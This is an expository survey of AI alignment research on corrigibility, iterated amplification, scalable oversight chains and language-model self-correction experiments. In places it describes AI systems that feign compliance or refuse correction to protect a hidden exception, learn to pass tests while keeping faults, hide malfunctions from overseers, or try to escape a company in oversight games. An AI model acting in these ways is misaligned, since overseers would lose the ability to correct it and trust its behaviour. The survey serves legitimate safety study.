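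The pull can also decay. If each generation is only 98% as willing to accept correction as the last, a 30% pull falls to 4% after 100 generations. In the evolutionary model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), alignment that people install while they control AI can similarly disappear after that control ends, unless aligned systems still gain some advantage from it. If alignment is only a disadvantage, it erodes faster when there are more AI generations per human generation.

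### Whether the overseers are a good reference

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, asked what happens if the overseers are wrong about their own values. They might give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. A perfectly corrigible AI would then help them towards the wrong result, as the biased verifier did in Yi and colleagues' theorem. Dai argued that anyone who concludes that corrigible AI is safe must assume a second basin, around the values that people ought to reach. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could benefit from it too, and corrigibility would lose much of its claimed advantage.

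One reply to Dai's post is that human overseers at least provide a stable reference. Every successor refers to the same overseers instead of to the AI before it, so misunderstandings do not build up along the chain. This answers the worry about copying well, but it does not remove a bias in the overseers themselves. Another reply is that corrigibility leaves people free to change their minds, whereas an AI that acts on its best guess about their values might make that guess permanent. Dai was not persuaded, because people who dislike counterarguments could use an obedient AI to entrench their mistakes. An AI that had learned their values might even reveal the problem, if others could inspect what it had learned.

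The overseers may also move, since people who rely on an AI will learn from it. Suppose that in each generation the AI moves 30% of the way towards its overseers and they move 3% of the way towards it. One eleventh of every random error then becomes a permanent shift in their shared position. The typical shift again grows with the square root of the number of generations, reaching 0.9 units after 100 generations and 9 after 10,000. Because the AI stays close to its overseers throughout, comparing the two would not reveal the shift. An independent record of what people valued at the start could reveal it, but nobody could tell from the record alone whether a change was a corruption or an improvement.

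In the same discussion, Abram Demski suggested aiming every generation at what people would value after more and better reflection. Building each one from the current best guess instead would be a random walk. His proposal would help if reflection leads different people, or the same person on different occasions, to similar conclusions. Another participant doubted that "true values" means anything without such convergence. If reflection doesn't converge, the intended values are not a single point, and distance from them has no clear meaning.

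### Wide in some directions and thin in others

Demski also guessed that the basin is thick along some dimensions and thin along others. If so, the total amount of error is a poor guide to whether an AI is inside the basin. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had raised a similar objection to Christiano's argument. He pointed out that a model with a million adjustable numbers can drift in a million directions, and that a broad basin requires something to pull the model back from every one.

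In the earlier calculation, with a 30% pull and an edge at 5 units, a chain crosses the edge in a single direction in about one generation in 2,800. With 100 independent directions, it would cross at least one edge in about one generation in 29. Critics of Byrnes's argument replied that the directions are not independent, because a single disposition to notice and repair faults could cover most of them. They added that training and deliberate redesign change a model in relatively few of the possible ways. These replies weaken the argument from the number of directions, but they do not show that the disposition covers every direction that matters.

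Byrnes's best example involves a single direction. An AI that wants to help its overseer learns how much she loves a friend and comes to care about the friend too. It resolves to obey her unless she turns against the friend. This exception may never come up, so the AI could pass almost any test of obedience. But if she asked it to remove the exception, it would refuse or pretend to comply.

Another example from the same debate is an AI that obeys only polite requests. It disobeys far more often than the previous AI, but someone can politely ask it to start obeying rude requests too. Whether an error lies inside the basin therefore depends less on its size than on whether it blocks its own repair. A developer who measured only the rate of disobedience would rank these two systems in the wrong order.

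One response to Byrnes was that goals can drift in any AI, corrigible or not, and that a more intelligent AI should be better at keeping its goals stable. Byrnes agreed that the problem is general, but replied that an AI might become able to do great harm before it is able to prevent its goals from drifting. Christiano's argument doesn't establish which would happen first.

### Faults that testing does not reach

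Human engineers can also move an AI closer to alignment by testing it, fixing the faults they find and testing again, while the AI cooperates. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepts that this process will quickly remove the visible faults, but expects it to "run out of fuel" before it reaches the most important ones. Gillen compares the task to building a cargo ship with only a lake to test it in. Tests on the lake will reveal leaks and excessive drag, but not how the hull behaves in an ocean storm after ten years of rust, so the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

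For an AI, the storm stands for the period after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Gillen lists faults that might appear only then. For example, an AI might seek the approval of an imagined overseer. This works well while the overseer knows more than the AI, but it may stop restraining the AI once the AI knows more. An honest AI could warn its developers about faults it has noticed, but it too would have to guess how its thinking will change.

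Suppose an AI has 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 80, and each round of testing removes half of the visible ones. After five rounds, the tests reveal 2.5 faults on average, 97% fewer than at the start, but 22.5 remain in total. Gillen adds that retraining may teach a model to pass the test without removing the cause of the fault. If one fix in five does only that, 38 faults remain, and the 15.5 masked ones are now harder to find. The loop has converged on a model that may fail when conditions change.

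Developers could respond by exposing the AI to new conditions gradually and correcting it throughout, or by reading its written reasoning for signs of trouble. Gillen replies that an AI more capable than human researchers may recognise the tests, and that many of these faults will not appear in its reasoning beforehand. The AI might also notice its goals changing while it is still willing to report the change, much as people often lose a religious faith in stages. When a critic raised this possibility, Gillen agreed that it could sometimes help, but expected many such changes to happen too quickly or too messily to catch.

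Gillen considers the iterative approach "near guaranteed to fail", which goes beyond the evidence. The judgment rests on imagining many designs that would pass every available test and then fail, and Gillen acknowledges that this exercise can produce implausible faults and so exaggerate the risk. Gillen has a much stronger case for the narrower point that a falling number of detected faults does not show that an AI is approaching the intended values. Gillen would prefer to understand in advance why an AI will remain correctable, as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) originally proposed. Engineers would then rely on repeated testing only for the AI's other properties.

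### A direction without a distance

Geoffrey Irving is more optimistic in *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, where he argues that an AI able to redesign itself could use von Neumann's result to make almost no errors. He points out that recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. But he concedes that "error" is a vague concept for humanlike thought, and that defining it in general would amount to specifying AI formally.

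*SAHOO* (2026) tries to measure changes in a system's goals with a "Goal Drift Index", which must stay below a learned limit as the system improves itself. Such an index can give a useful warning that behaviour has changed, but it does not measure distance from the intended values. A system with bad values that never change would show no drift, and one whose values were improving quickly might exceed the limit.

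Christiano's argument establishes that an error in an AI's aims need not be permanent if the AI accepts correction for the right reason and it or its overseers can tell which of two successors is better. This comparison does not require a full measure of distance from ideal values, and overseers can often make it without being able to describe those values. But a series of improvements can stop short of the goal, and a preference for the better successor does not establish how large an error the process can tolerate. The argument therefore makes a basin of attraction plausible, but does not show that it is broad or that any existing AI is inside it.

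Developers could test parts of the claim by planting known faults of different kinds in a model and checking whether it reports them and helps remove them. Faults that block their own repair, like the secret exception for a friend, would be the most informative to test. Success would not show that the model would do the same for faults its developers had never thought of.

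## Amplification: building a stronger overseer from a weaker one

An overseer choosing between two successors has to judge which is better, and this gets harder once both are more capable than the overseer. Christiano proposed giving the overseer help from the assistants it has already trained. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls this iterated amplification.

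### Splitting a question and training on the answer

One of their examples is a city that must choose between two designs for a transit system. The procedure has five steps:

1. The overseer, usually a person, splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design costs and which neighbourhoods it serves badly.
2. Copies of the current assistant answer the smaller questions.
3. The overseer combines the answers, which takes value judgments, such as how to weigh cost against convenience.
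4. Developers train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's proposal, calls this step distillation.
5. The new assistant replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats with harder questions.

The overseer working with copies of the assistant should answer slightly better than one copy alone, so the assistant always has something better to imitate. If all goes well, the final assistant behaves like a huge team of copies of the overseer. No outside score defines a good answer. The assistant learns the goal only from how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, so the overseer is the outside reference in every round.

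Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, the assistant was given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to find an item's position after up to 63 shuffles. To find the position after 16 shuffles, the overseer asked the assistant where the item would be after 8, then asked the same question again from that position. A short program served as the overseer, and a second model learned to imitate it. Across the five problems, the method needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The method learned at worst modestly more slowly than ordinary training and used about twice as much computation per question.

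The assistant began with random answers, so its starting error was about as high as possible, but it still learned. It could do so because the overseer program made no mistakes and a lookup that was always right answered the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle puts an item. The experiment shows that a bad first assistant need not matter if the overseer is sound. It doesn't show what happens when the overseer errs, or whether people can split real questions in this way.

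*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a related modern method, in which a model calls itself on parts of a long task. The researchers recorded such runs from a model with 480 billion parameters, filtered them, and trained a model with 8 billion to imitate them. The small model improved substantially, but it learned from a much stronger one, whereas amplification has to build a stronger overseer from a weaker one.

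### How small errors multiply

In the shuffling problem, accuracy slipped a little with each level of difficulty, because a harder question needed several correct answers from the level below. If a final answer depends on *n* sub-answers that must all be right, and each is wrong independently with probability *e*, the chance of success is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1% and 100 sub-answers, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%.

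| Error per sub-answer | 10 sub-answers | 100 sub-answers | 1,000 sub-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Distillation makes this worse because the new assistant fails as often as the whole team did, and then becomes one member of the next team. Suppose each team has ten members and the first assistant fails once in a million answers. The failure rate is 0.1% after three rounds, 9.5% after five and 63% after six.

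Some questions are less sensitive to errors. An overseer who averages ten cost estimates, for example, can tolerate a bad one. Correlated errors damage a majority vote, but they even help here, because ten copies that always fail together fail no more often than one. Christiano worried mainly about a different failure, in which a helper stops trying to help and corrupts any answer it contributes to. Averaging gives little protection against this.

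### Buying reliability back

In 2016 Christiano proposed to offset this growth with what he called reliability amplification. Three copies of a system discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the combined system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. This adapts von Neumann's redundancy to decisions that have more than one good answer.

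Let *ε* be the chance that an assistant fails. A team of *n* assistants fails with a probability of at most *nε*. If three such teams fail independently, and two sound teams always outvote a bad one, the vote fails only when at least two teams do, which has a probability of at most 3(*nε*)². A full round therefore reduces the failure rate if

3*n*²*ε*² < *ε*, or *ε* < 1/(3*n*²)

This is a starting-error threshold of the same form as the one for quantum computers. With ten assistants per team it is 0.33%, and with 100 it is 0.0033%. These figures come from an upper bound, so a loop with a higher starting error might still improve. Christiano claimed only that the scheme would work for a sufficiently small *ε*.

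He also noted that the overseer's reliability and the quality of training limit what the scheme can achieve. If imperfect training adds a failure rate *f* in every round, the new rate is 3*n*²*ε*² + *f*. With ten assistants and *f* = 0.05%, failures settle near 0.06% if they start below 0.27%. The scheme also has a per-round noise threshold of *f* = 0.083%, above which the bound gives no guarantee from any starting point.

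Sound teams may not always outvote a bad one. Let *q* be the chance that the group adopts the bad proposal when exactly one team is bad. If the group can't recognise good proposals at all, *q* is one third and voting doesn't reduce failures. For a single vote to offset the tenfold increase in failures from using a team of ten, *q* must be below 3.3%, however rarely the assistants fail at the start. Developers could hold several votes in a row, but each takes time the assistants could spend on the problem. Suppose a round of amplification adds 10 units of capability and multiplies failures by 10, while each vote removes 2 units of capability. If a vote divides failures by 3, about two votes cancel the increase and most of the capability gain remains. If a vote divides them by only 1.3, cancelling the increase takes nine votes, which remove more capability than the round added.

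The formula also assumes that failures are random. Voting increases the failure rate on any question that the assistant usually gets wrong, and Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem. He also listed other conditions. The sound copies must be able to recognise each other's answers as good. If an assistant picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers can't agree, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. No bad copy may be much cleverer than the others, since it could persuade them to side with it or include something harmful that they can't detect. When a task takes many decisions, the copies need a shared plan, because a vote for one copy's first move may commit the group to a strategy that only that copy understands.

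Redundancy works extremely well where these conditions hold. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate model call chose each move, and the system sampled more answers until one led every other by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes with it, the vote is right with probability

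1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four gives 99%. The system used fairly small models and finished without an error. It also discarded answers in the wrong format, because formatting mistakes often accompanied confused reasoning that several samples might share.

As in any such vote, *p* must be above 50% for each move. Meyerson and colleagues could meet this condition because they gave the models the steps in advance, and every step was tiny and had one right answer. Few questions of value can be divided into steps like these.

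### Sound helpers and an unsound whole

Voting can remove a failure only if the other copies recognise it. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued that amplification could go wrong without any helper failing. He drew on John Searle's thought experiment about a person who understands no Chinese but holds a conversation in it by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The person's decency has no effect on what the conversation is about. Yudkowsky feared that a large team of helpers would be in the same position. If each works for a day on a fragment, the team might design something that no member understands, and a helper can apply its values only to what it understands. For instance, helpers who can just about learn algebra in a day might together invent a training method that rests on advanced calculus, and none of them could judge whether the method serves a good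 purpose. The result could then be harmful even if every sub-answer were correct and *e* were zero.

Christiano replied that he was not inferring the alignment of the whole from that of the parts. He thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever output wins the most approval. His plan was to start with weak assistants that contain no such search, combine them in ways that don't introduce one, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning assistants could still set up a dangerous search, in which case his argument would fail. He thought the disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be divided into pieces that people understand, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on concrete tasks.

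Yudkowsky's second objection was that checking an output can miss faults. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. A perfect imitation of a decent person would have no such hidden behavior, but training yields only approximations. An assistant that differs from the person only in being slightly less clever may be safe, but one that people simply can't tell apart from the person may still have any fault that people can't detect.

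Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He proposed that the amplified overseer, which should be smarter than the assistant in training, examine the assistant's reasoning as well as its answers. He also proposed that developers search for situations in which the assistant would behave badly. He called both tasks hard but saw no reason yet to think them impossible. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which a person helped by the current model inspects that model at intervals during training.

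A third objection was that the process could settle on wrong answers. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, could improve by studying its own games because the rules determine who won. A network that only refined its own evaluation of a position could settle on a wrong one, and nothing in the process would correct it. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting the overseer think for as long as necessary, but he expected that people who did so would reach good enough answers. Iterated amplification therefore depends on the overseer's considered judgment being good enough, an assumption that Wei Dai questioned in the case of corrigibility.

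In a related discussion, a defender of the approach stressed that each new AI would be only slightly smarter than the last trusted one. For example, an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would greatly help build one with an IQ of 200. The likely objection was that nobody knows how to build the first trustworthy AI in the chain. Even if the first AI were trustworthy, the defence works only if small steps are safer than large ones.

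### Small steps and large steps

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports an early test in which a weak model labelled examples for a slightly stronger one, which then labelled examples for the next. On chess puzzles, several small steps gave clearly better results than one large step. The gain was small on language tasks and absent when the models learned to predict human preferences, the task closest to learning values.

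Later experiments were similarly mixed. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a weak model trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which trained GPT-4o mini. The intermediate model prevented some of the loss in accuracy, but GPT-4o mini still reproduced too many of the weak model's mistakes. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that intermediate models consistently lowered a measure of how much the final model deceived its supervisor, perhaps because their knowledge covered cases that the weak model's did not. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when a model with 7 billion parameters learned from another of the same size than when it learned from one with 1.5 billion. But going from 3 to 7 billion also produced a larger gain than going from 1.5 to 3 billion, even though the ratios are similar, so relative size can't fully explain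 the results.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the most systematic attempt to relate the overseer's success to the capability gap between overseer and opponent. Models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that may be more capable. In one, the opponent hides a malfunction in a program and the overseer looks for it. In another, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a company. The other two are Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy, and a debate before a judge. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess, using scores from a public ranking of language models. On this scale, a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven.

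They used the results to calculate how well a chain of overseers would do, where each model, once judged safe, oversees the next. For an AI 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the hidden-malfunction game and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. Success generally fell as the gap between the AI and the first overseer grew.

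The formula behind these estimates shows why smaller steps are not always better. Let *A* be the overseer's rating advantage in the game when both sides have equal general ability, *D* the total gap and *n* the number of steps. If skill on both sides rises point for point with general ability, the chain succeeds with probability

[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]^*n*

| Steps across an 800-point gap | No advantage | *A* = 400 | *A* = 800 |
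|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% | 88.3% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27.0% | 86.8% |
| 20 | about 0% | 9.3% | 77.9% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier but add contests, and the overseers must win them all. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, a single large step is best, though still very unlikely to succeed. Engels and colleagues proved this for games that strongly favour the overseen model.

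The experiments tested only single steps, so the results for chains are calculations that assume one contest doesn't affect the next. A real overseer that had let a fault through might be worse at finding the same fault later. The models also played villains because they were prompted to. In the hidden-malfunction game, stronger opponents did better mainly because more of their programs worked, not because they hid the malfunction better. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about real oversight, but the trade-off between the size and number of steps holds wherever one failed step ruins the chain.

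A single step of oversight can be more reliable than these games suggest. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), copies of GPT-5.4-mini supervised GPT-5.4 on software tasks, and a procedure adjusted the overseers' caution to meet a chosen error rate. With a target of 5%, the rate of misaligned outcomes was 7.1% with one overseer and 6.4% with two. With a target of 20%, the rates were 21.4% and 20.7%. The method kept failures close to the target at one level of oversight, but a chain of levels would need a far lower target because its failures accumulate.

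### Critics who judge critics

An overseer can read a chain of critiques instead of training a chain of models. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a judgment is easier still. They recruited 32 graduates for five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each. Some participants answered the questions, others critiqued two answers and gave their own, and others did the same with two critiques. The last column of the table gives the result of a vote among first-level critiques, using about as much total effort as a critique of critiques.

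| Test | One answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, but voting alone also achieved most of the second level's gain over a single critique. The second level's largest advantage over voting was four points, in mathematics, or fewer than three questions out of 64. A third level, tried on two tests, also beat voting by a few points.

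Wen and colleagues then chose questions on which models did better than the participants. On hard mathematics problems, people alone scored 43.8% and a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored 63.3%. People who critiqued the model's answers reached 68.8%, those who judged its critiques 70.3%, and those one level higher 65.6%. Across both tests and two models, people scored between 1.6 points below and 8.6 points above the AI output they were judging, with no steady improvement at higher levels. This is encouraging for human oversight, but Wen and colleagues had removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, which excludes the consistent errors that an overseer most needs to catch.

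The participants also grew more confident at most levels, which Wen and colleagues took as a sign that judging had become easier. But in an experiment that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report in *Confirmation Bias*, people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of oversight, and point out that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate ones.

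When models judged their own critiques, extra levels added little. Given two wrong answers to a hard question, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer 1–2% of the time at every level. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did so 13.6% of the time at the first level and 2.7% at the third. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models were right between 42% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

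These mixed pairs decide whether such a chain improves. Suppose a critic always keeps an answer that both inputs share, and is right about a mixed pair with probability *m*. If the share of right answers is *a* and the two inputs are independent, one level changes that share by

*a*(1 − *a*)(2*m* − 1)

Accuracy rises from any starting point between 0 and 100% if *m* is above 50%, and falls if *m* is below 50%. The threshold therefore applies to the critic's ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and the starting error affects only the speed of the change. Qwen's 55.5% at the first level is just above the threshold. But two answers from the same model are seldom independent, so both are wrong more often than the formula assumes, and there is almost no recovery from such pairs.

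An agent may fail to repair its work even when an overseer correctly tells it that the work is faulty. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on series of requests in which later work depends on earlier work. A flawless supervisor told the agent only whether each piece of work had passed. More than half of the faults survived a round of repair, and between 26% and 55% of the series ended before completion, depending on the agent. The agents had to work out for themselves what was wrong, and even the best was barely better than chance at telling its faulty code from its correct code. A chain of overseers needs to explain faults as well as detect them, and explaining them is harder when the overseer only partly understands the system.

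### Whether there is a maximum step

None of these experiments found a maximum step size, meaning a gap beyond which oversight suddenly fails. In the games, success declined gradually as the gap widened. The formula gives a *best* step size, which depends on the overseer's advantage. Without that advantage, no step is small enough to make a long chain safe.

A maximum step size would still be different from a starting-error threshold. Step size is the difference in capability between two generations, which developers can choose each time, while starting error is a fault in the first overseer. An overseer with perfect values might miss a fault in a much more capable assistant, and one that mistakes flattery for kindness could pass that mistake on however small the steps are. Engels and colleagues assumed the first overseer was trustworthy, so their calculations can't show how much starting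 error a chain would tolerate.

Step size is closer to per-round noise, since a larger step gives more faults a chance to get through. In the earlier example with teams of ten, the bound on *f* was 0.083% per round, or about one in 1,200. If *f* is the chance that an overseer loses one of Engels and colleagues' contests, the overseer would need a lead of about 1,230 rating points over the AI it oversees, in the skill that the contest tests, to meet that bound.

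The weak-to-strong experiments also can't separate the effect of the supervisor's error rate from the effect of the capability gap between supervisor and student, because a smaller supervisor makes more mistakes and is also further behind its student. Researchers could separate them by planting known errors in supervisors of equal ability and varying the size of the student.

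## Experiments on revising a single answer

A model that revises its own answer is easier to study than a chain of overseers, because its weights stay the same and researchers can count the errors each round fixes and introduces. The early experiments still seemed to contradict one another, and researchers took about a year to find out why.

### Early gains and where they came from

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Each rewriting prompt included the earlier drafts and criticisms, and the model received no extra training. GPT-4 improved on all seven tasks, but by very different amounts. Its score rose from 15% to 45% on writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given words, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on mathematics.

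Madaan and colleagues blamed the small gain in mathematics on errors that the models failed to notice. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain exceeded five points.

On the sentence task, the average score of three models rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and then 49.7% over three rounds. Each gain was about half the one before, so the score would have levelled off near 53% if the pattern had continued. A steady loop follows the same pattern when its end point is far from perfect.

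*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) challenged other reports of successful self-correction. Several earlier experiments, including some with Reflexion, had used the answer key to end the loop as soon as the model was right, so no right answer could be revised into a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction with the key and without it.

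| Model and test | First answer | With the key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, everyday reasoning | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, everyday reasoning | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |

Even the gains made with the answer key may involve little self-correction. The everyday-reasoning test offers five options per question. A model that is told its answer is wrong, and guesses at random among the options it hasn't tried, will find the right one within two rounds half the time. Such guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

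Without the key, GPT-3.5 lost almost half of its accuracy on this test in the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options looked relevant enough for the model to switch to one when the prompt cast doubt on its first choice. They also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 with three wordings of the feedback request, and all three lowered accuracy.

A poor first draft can also make revision look better than it is. For the sentence task, Self-Refine explained the requirements better in its correction prompts than in its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision with the same correction prompts lowered the score to 75.1%.

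Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found two flaws in much of the literature. Some experimenters had leaked the right answers into the revision loop, and others had given the model weak or even wrong instructions for its first attempt. Experiments on removing harmful content often started from drafts the model had written without being told to avoid harm. Other researchers let the model use a search engine for the revision but not for the first answer.

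Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study published by May 2024 had shown models correcting themselves through prompts alone on general tasks. The exception was tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check the names one at a time. They also found good evidence that revision works with reliable outside feedback, or after training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples.

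### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCoRe, a method that uses only a model's own answers to train it to revise. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. The break-even accuracy in the last column is calculated from the repair and spoiling rates.

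| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 7% | 8% | 46% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% | 62% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% | 86% |

Kumar and colleagues reported that training improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Most of that difference comes from the original model losing 11.2 points on its second attempt, while the trained model gained 4.4. The trained model improved mainly by leaving right answers alone. If it had changed right answers to wrong ones as often as the original model did, its second attempt would have scored about 48%. If it had instead corrected wrong answers only as often as the original, it would still have scored about 62%.

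Two simpler training methods failed. When the model learned from a fixed collection of corrected mistakes, it got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the new mistakes it made after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write the best first answer it could and then change almost nothing. SCoRe therefore begins by rewarding only the second attempt, with a penalty that keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. It then rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a heavy penalty for the reverse.

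The rewards came from an answer checker, so training relied on an outside reference even though the finished model revises without one. A developer who wanted to train a model to revise its value judgments would need a substitute for the checker. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested only one round of revision, and they warn that later rounds may be less effective.

### Finding an error and repairing it

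Revision can fail because the model doesn't notice an error or because it can't fix one. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested noticing and fixing separately. They collected step-by-step solutions to five kinds of simple problem, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four kinds, people marked the first mistake in each solution and agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, a program did most of the marking. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

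Tyen and colleagues then told another model, PaLM 2, where its first mistake was, and the model rewrote that step and continued from there. It repaired between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. For most tasks, the repairs outweighed the damage once the stated location was right at least 60% to 70% of the time. No model they tested reached this threshold for the critic's accuracy across all the tasks together.

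Models still had this weakness two years later. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the error in a student's solution even when given the correct solution.

Comments from users help for the same reason. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a large model fixed 70% of naturally occurring faults on its own and 89% after reading the user's comments. A small model improved more, from 26% to 53%, but still left almost half of the faults in place.

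*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much excellent feedback can improve a model's answers. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the right answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times. Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, a maths contest, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below what they would have scored if they had used all the sound feedback.

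The models revised only answers already known to be wrong, so accuracy would have approached 100% if they had fixed the same fraction of the remaining errors in each round. It levelled off because the remaining errors were increasingly hard to fix.

Jiang and colleagues examined the errors that Claude 3.7 had not corrected after ten rounds on four of the tests. In 63% to 100% of these cases, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to use it. They found no explanation in the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models repeatedly failed on different questions, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the errors. Having the model write 25 new answers and discard those it had already tried reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

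A model working alone is usually limited more by its ability to find errors than by its ability to fix them. Fixing them becomes the main limit when someone supplies a good diagnosis. However, the two abilities are not fully separate. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected 29% when told to verify its work, probably because it solved some problems again from scratch. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and corrected 27%.

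It is also unclear how much a model's blind spot for its own text contributes to the problem. The earlier figure of 64.5% came from errors that the experimenter had planted. *Self-Correction Bench* also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4% to 11% of these when they were presented as someone else's work. Many of the rest may involve knowledge that the model lacks.

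Most of these results come from models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer reasoning models check their work while writing an answer, and the texts used to train them contain far more corrections. *Self-Correction Bench* examined ordinary training sets and found that the typical example contained no word, such as "wait" or "however", that might signal a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. A separate round of critique may therefore repeat checks the model has already made.

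### Why the task matters

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared many correction methods on seven sets of questions and averaged the results over several models. The Self-Refine method raised the average score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%, but only from 80.0% to 81.1% on a test of everyday reasoning. The large gain on GPQA may reflect a weak initial prompt of the kind Kamoi and colleagues criticised, because the first attempts scored below the 25% expected from guessing among that test's usual four options.

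The source of the feedback mattered too. Reflexion raised the average score on school mathematics from 86.5% to 89.9% when it could use outside tools, but lowered it to 67.6% without them.

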